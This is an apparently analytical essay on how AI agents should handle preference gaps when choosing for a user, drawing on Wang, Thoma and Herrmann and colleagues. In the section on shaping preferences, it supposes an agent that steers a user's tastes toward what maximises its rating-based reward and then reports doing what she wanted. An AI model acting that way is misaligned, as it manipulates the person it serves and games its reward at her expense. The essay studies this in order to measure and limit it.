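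The obstacle for Wang is that AI agents can't revise their objectives as freely as people can. He admits he can't prove this and accepts it as fact based on expert opinion. Upbringing and surroundings also shape how people revise their aims, but Wang thinks that people, unlike self-modifying systems, don't usually revise them to serve a higher authority's purposes.

Even if Wang is right about AI agents, a human adviser can't resolve Mira's choice either. Suppose her travel agent thinks about it for an hour and comes to prefer Barcelona. This changes his preferences but doesn't fill the gap in hers. If he books Barcelona for that reason, then from her point of view he has merely picked it. The difference in kind is therefore between Mira and anyone else who chooses for her, human or not.

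The mixed judgment standard is an exception because it lets the surrogate's deliberation settle a conflict among the patient's values. But its justification depends on the patient being unable to deliberate and the surrogate being someone she trusts. Mira can deliberate, and her agent may not have earned her trust.

This weakens Wang's reasons for building AI agents that can resolve choices. One reason is that an agent may face a choice where picking seems wrong and there is no time to ask. If people can foresee the choice, they can instruct the agent in advance. They can't do this for choices nobody foresaw, which may be common for an agent that does many kinds of work. But if the agent formed a new preference in those cases, it would still not be its principal's preference, so it is unclear why acting on it would be more appropriate than tossing a coin.

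Another reason concerns trust. Wang says that if Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would suspect something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make important decisions. He thinks people may feel the same way about an AI agent that never finds a choice hard. But an agent could answer this suspicion by recognising hard choices and telling its principal about them, without having to resolve them.

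Wang's remaining reason is accountability. He argues that AI systems, if they can be accountable at all, can answer for a hard choice only when they resolve it rather than leave it to chance. This seems too strong even for humans, since a trustee who tosses a coin between two charities still has to answer for using a coin and for overlooking any better charity. Whoever chooses the procedure can answer for it, and for Mira's agent that is usually the company that designed the tie-break.

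However, Wang worries about conflicting goals, unexplained decisions and trade-offs that perhaps people should make. He notes that an agent needs to adjust its objectives only within certain limits to resolve a choice, which is less than the full autonomy that some researchers say AI must never have. But the boundary between the two may be very fine, and he isn't sure the risk is worth taking.

Wang offers these points as a framework for weighing gains against risks and doesn't reach a verdict. The case against letting an agent revise its objectives looks stronger when the agent chooses on someone's behalf. If Mira's agent revised its objectives while choosing her weekend, the change could carry over, without anyone's agreement, to her next booking or to the bookings of other customers who share the same system.

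### One tie-break for millions of users

If the company is responsible for the tie-break, it becomes less clear whom the agent stands in for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for some human. That human could be a "low-level" agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the choice, or a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many artificial agents at once. Whom the agent stands in for affects how to describe the choice, because from Mira's perspective her agent is choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, while from the designer's it is applying a rule for everyone who is torn between them.

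A rule can be bad even if nobody could object to any single booking. Suppose 1,000 customers share Mira's preferences, and queues and full restaurants lower a trip's score by one point on both models for every 250 of them in the city. If a fixed tie-break sends them all to Barcelona, each gets (−2, 6) instead of (2, 10). If the company splits them evenly, half get Barcelona at (0, 8), which is better than (−2, 6), and the other half get Lisbon with the voucher at (9, 1), which they don't rank below (−2, 6).

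Users have reason to welcome this kind of coordination. Thoma cites an argument by Gogoll and Müller that drivers who could each choose their car's ethics settings might all choose selfish ones, even though everyone would prefer a world of more altruistic cars. In a short LSE article, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma also writes that a designer can ask which driving styles are collectively safest when the cars interact, while an individual driver has to take the other cars' behaviour as given. In such cases, a designer who considers the whole system may find a rule that each user would accept.

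Thoma argues that the individual's and the designer's perspectives conflict when choices involve risk. Individuals often avoid gambles that are favourable on average, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. A designer who considers thousands of similar gambles together has a strong reason to accept them all, because the overall result will almost certainly be better. Suppose each customer can have a sure trip worth 5 points or an even chance of trips worth 11 and 3. A single customer who gambles has a 50 per cent chance of ending up worse off. If 10,000 customers gamble independently, their average will almost certainly lie between 6.8 and 7.2. But about 5,000 of them will get the trip worth 3, and they will benefit from the higher average only if the company shares out the gains.

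Thoma considers two arguments for taking the user's perspective. One is that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices they had no part in designing and that make sense only for the system as a whole. This argument matters if users are the only people who can plausibly be responsible, which is disputed. Some laws do hold users liable, though, as in Germany, where individual users are liable for damage caused by parking distance control systems.

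The other argument is that reasonable people disagree about many trade-offs, so companies and officials should stay neutral by letting users adjust their agents' settings, rather than impose one answer on everybody. Supporters of adjustable settings often say that compulsory settings would be paternalistic, but Thoma observes that they are assuming the choice belonged to the user in the first place.

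The choice of where to spend a weekend belongs to Mira, so her agent should take her perspective and follow any tie-break she has set. But many users will never open the settings, so the company has to choose a default for them. Thoma points out that designers could build an agent around their best estimate of users' values without giving users any control. The agent would then take the users' perspective, but most of the responsibility would stay with the designers. Similarly, a company should choose the default that its customers would most likely endorse and take responsibility for the results.

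Human organisations also have policies for their advisers. A travel agency may tell its staff to recommend certain hotels, and a hospital may have a protocol for cases where two treatments are equally suitable. An AI agent's policy differs in degree, because it is applied more uniformly and may be harder to avoid. Employees interpret a policy in different ways and sometimes ignore it, and a dissatisfied customer can go to another agency. A million copies of one agent will apply the same rule in the same way, and rival companies may run their agents on the same underlying model. It therefore makes sense to inspect the rule and the overall pattern of bookings, as one would inspect a public policy, and not just individual complaints.

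### Shaping the preferences the agent is meant to fill in

So far, Mira's preferences have stayed fixed while her agent decided what to do about the gaps in them. But an agent that talks to her can also change her preferences. If it describes Gaudí's buildings every time she mentions a holiday, she may come to prefer Barcelona. The agent can then book Barcelona and truthfully say that it did what she wanted.

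All of the decision rules permit this. Before the conversation, Barcelona was undominated and ranked first on one value model. Afterwards, it ranks first on all of them. If the agent had talked her out of a firm preference for Lisbon, she could complain that it went against her earlier preferences. But her earlier preferences didn't favour either city, so she can't complain on that basis.

An agent may have an incentive to influence Mira's preferences even if no seller pays it to. Suppose its developers reward it according to how highly she rates her trips afterwards, and that the two models' scales can be compared directly. Mira could get a trip worth 11 if she cared only about price and food, but at most 10 if she cared only about architecture. The agent would get a higher reward by pushing her to care only about price and food, so it would fill the gap in her preferences for a reason unrelated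 to what matters to her.

Human advisers also persuade people, often with good results. A friend who loves Gaudí may give Mira a lasting interest in architecture, and she may thank him for it. An agent can't avoid all influence either, because it has to mention one city first. Treating every preference she forms after a conversation as suspect would be a mistake, because it would rule out the deliberation people use to resolve hard choices.

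The differences again seem to be differences of degree. A salesman meets Mira once, and she knows what he is selling. An agent may talk to her every day, remember what moved her last time, and use what has worked on millions of other people. She may also have stopped looking at the alternatives herself. Few shoppers in the experiments by Salvi and colleagues noticed the steering, so she can't count on noticing it either.

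Designers can measure some of the agent's influence on a customer's choice. Suppose a company randomly chooses which city its agent describes first for 200 customers who were torn beforehand. If 65 out of 100 choose Barcelona when it comes first and 35 out of 100 when it comes second, the difference is very unlikely to reflect their tastes, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 such tests. The company can then change the presentation until the order matters less. The agent should also keep a record of Mira's model set from before the conversation, so that a later system can tell which preferences she already had and which appeared after the agent spoke.

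The duty of loyalty helps distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. An agent that describes both cities to help Mira decide is acting for her benefit, even if she ends up preferring the one it described better. It would be disloyal to praise Barcelona because the agent's owner earns more if she chooses it, whether or not she comes to agree with the praise.

### What the agent can do that its principal cannot

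People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs because that person knows more or can do more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples financial advisers who charge unwelcome fees and doctors who spend less time on a case than the patient would like. It proposes judging an AI agent by its alignment (how closely its values match the principal's), its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which options and decisions it has access to).

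One of their examples weighs accuracy against alignment. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or she can leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob could decide for her after learning one of the amounts that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But half the time he values opening the box 4 points more than she does, and the other half 3 points less. With these biases he earns her only 1.92, so she should keep the decision. (The paper reports a much wider margin on its own scoring system, mostly because its total leaves out two of the gains listed in its table.)

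In another example, two people differ only in which options they can reach. Alice has access to three boxes, which are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. If each is equally likely to come up and she opens only those that don't lose money on average, she earns 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he earns 1.9 per box. Alice would therefore do at least as well by hiring him, even if he kept up to 1.23 per box for himself. Herrmann and colleagues add that it can even make sense to delegate to someone who wants to harm you, provided the worst of his options is better than the best of yours.

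These are cases of context-specific delegation, where the principal hands over a particular kind of decision. Universal delegation, where she is willing to hand over any decision, requires far more. If she and the agent share the same values, she must trust its expectations completely, so that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she expects at least that much too. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, she must come to agree with the agent's ranking of acts once she learns its beliefs and values. Otherwise, she would rather choose for herself between any two acts they ranked differently.

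The framework assumes that the principal has a single utility function, so it doesn't directly cover Mira. It could be extended by requiring that the agent never take a dominated option, which is a more sensible condition for broad delegation than requiring delegation to be at least as good on every value model. The stricter condition would make universal delegation impossible for anyone with a preference gap. Whichever city the agent chose, the other city would score higher on one of Mira's models, and she would fail the same test if she chose for herself.

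Context-specific delegation can still pass the stricter test. Suppose Mira's agent can find unadvertised discounts worth 2 points on both models, and its fee costs half a point on each. If she would have tossed a coin between Lisbon with the voucher and Barcelona, and the agent does the same, her expected scores rise from (6.5, 6.5) to (8, 8). But if the agent always books Barcelona, delegating gives her (3.5, 11.5), which she doesn't rank against the (6.5, 6.5) she would get by choosing for herself. Depending on how the agent breaks ties, her inability to rank two trips can therefore leave her unable to rank delegating against not delegating.

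Greater reach also allows greater harm. Herrmann and colleagues mention that AI systems may have sophisticated manipulation techniques that people lack, and may get into situations people wouldn't face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Human professionals have extra reach too, since a doctor can prescribe drugs and a broker can trade on an exchange. Societies usually respond by licensing professionals for particular activities and leaving other decisions with the client, rather than demanding that professionals share all their clients' values. Designers can do the same with an agent by letting it search, hold reservations and spend up to a limit, but not borrow money or sign contracts in Mira's name. These limits reduce the harm it can do if its values differ from hers.

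Mira could also learn from experience when to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues describe a procedure in which the principal repeatedly tries delegating and not delegating, and settles on whichever works better. Their preliminary simulations converged on the best policy, but they caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. After ten weekends away, Mira will have a fair idea of whether her agent finds good fares, but she can't use repeated trials to learn whether to let it sell her flat. Her experience is also a poorer guide if the agent has been shaping her tastes, because she will judge its bookings by preferences it helped shape.
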